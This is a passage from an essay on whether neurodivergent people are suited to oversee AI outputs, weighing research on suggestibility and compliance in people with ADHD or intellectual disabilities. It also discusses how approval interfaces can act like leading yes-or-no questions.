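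The evidence on ADHD is similar. Gudjonsson, Young and Bramham (2007), in *Interrogative suggestibility in adults diagnosed with attention-deficit hyperativity disorder (ADHD)*, tested 36 adults with ADHD and 36 from the general population. According to *Identification and support of autistic individuals within the UK Criminal Justice System*, research of this kind has found that people with ADHD are no more suggestible than others but answer "don't know" more often. That habit could be useful in an overseer, provided the interface lets them refer a case to someone else instead of making them accept or reject it.

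Frances (2009) summarises a study of 90 male prisoners who took tests of compliance and suggestibility within ten days of arriving in prison. King's College London reports that ADHD symptoms were linked to compliance but not to suggestibility, and that prisoners with symptoms were more likely to say they had made a false confession. The study scored symptoms in an unusual group, so the findings may not apply to office workers diagnosed with ADHD.

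So if neurodivergent people do differ from others, they seem more likely to differ in compliance than in what they can be led to believe. That might matter less with an AI than with a police officer, since compliance comes from wanting to please others and avoid conflict, and people may not care much about pleasing software. But overseers also work for people. Someone who correctly thinks the AI is wrong may still approve its output because a manager wants the queue cleared, and an experiment with only a chatbot and a participant would not reveal this.

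Circumstances can also make people more suggestible. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust* describes people who doubt their memory, expect to succeed and trust others as the most suggestible. The unsure students who talked to an AI had no reason yet to distrust it, and this combination of doubt and trust may be partly why so many of them gave in.

For people with intellectual disabilities, the usual test of suggestibility may not distinguish suggestibility from difficulty remembering. *Interrogative suggestibility among witnesses with mild intellectual disabilities* points out that the test relies on a spoken story, whereas witnesses have usually seen an event. A person who has forgotten the story may accept a false detail but reject the same detail if they can look at the evidence. An overseer can often look at the evidence, so a high score would be a poor reason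 to exclude someone from the job.

How an interface presents a decision may matter more. *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability* explains that open questions produce fuller answers, while yes-or-no questions can reduce accuracy if people guess or don't fully understand. Suggestive questions are riskier still. An "approve" button beside an AI's answer is a yes-or-no question that suggests the reply. Having overseers decide first, as in the meal experiment, would be closer to good interviewing practice, but the evidence comes from interviews with people, not from work with AI.
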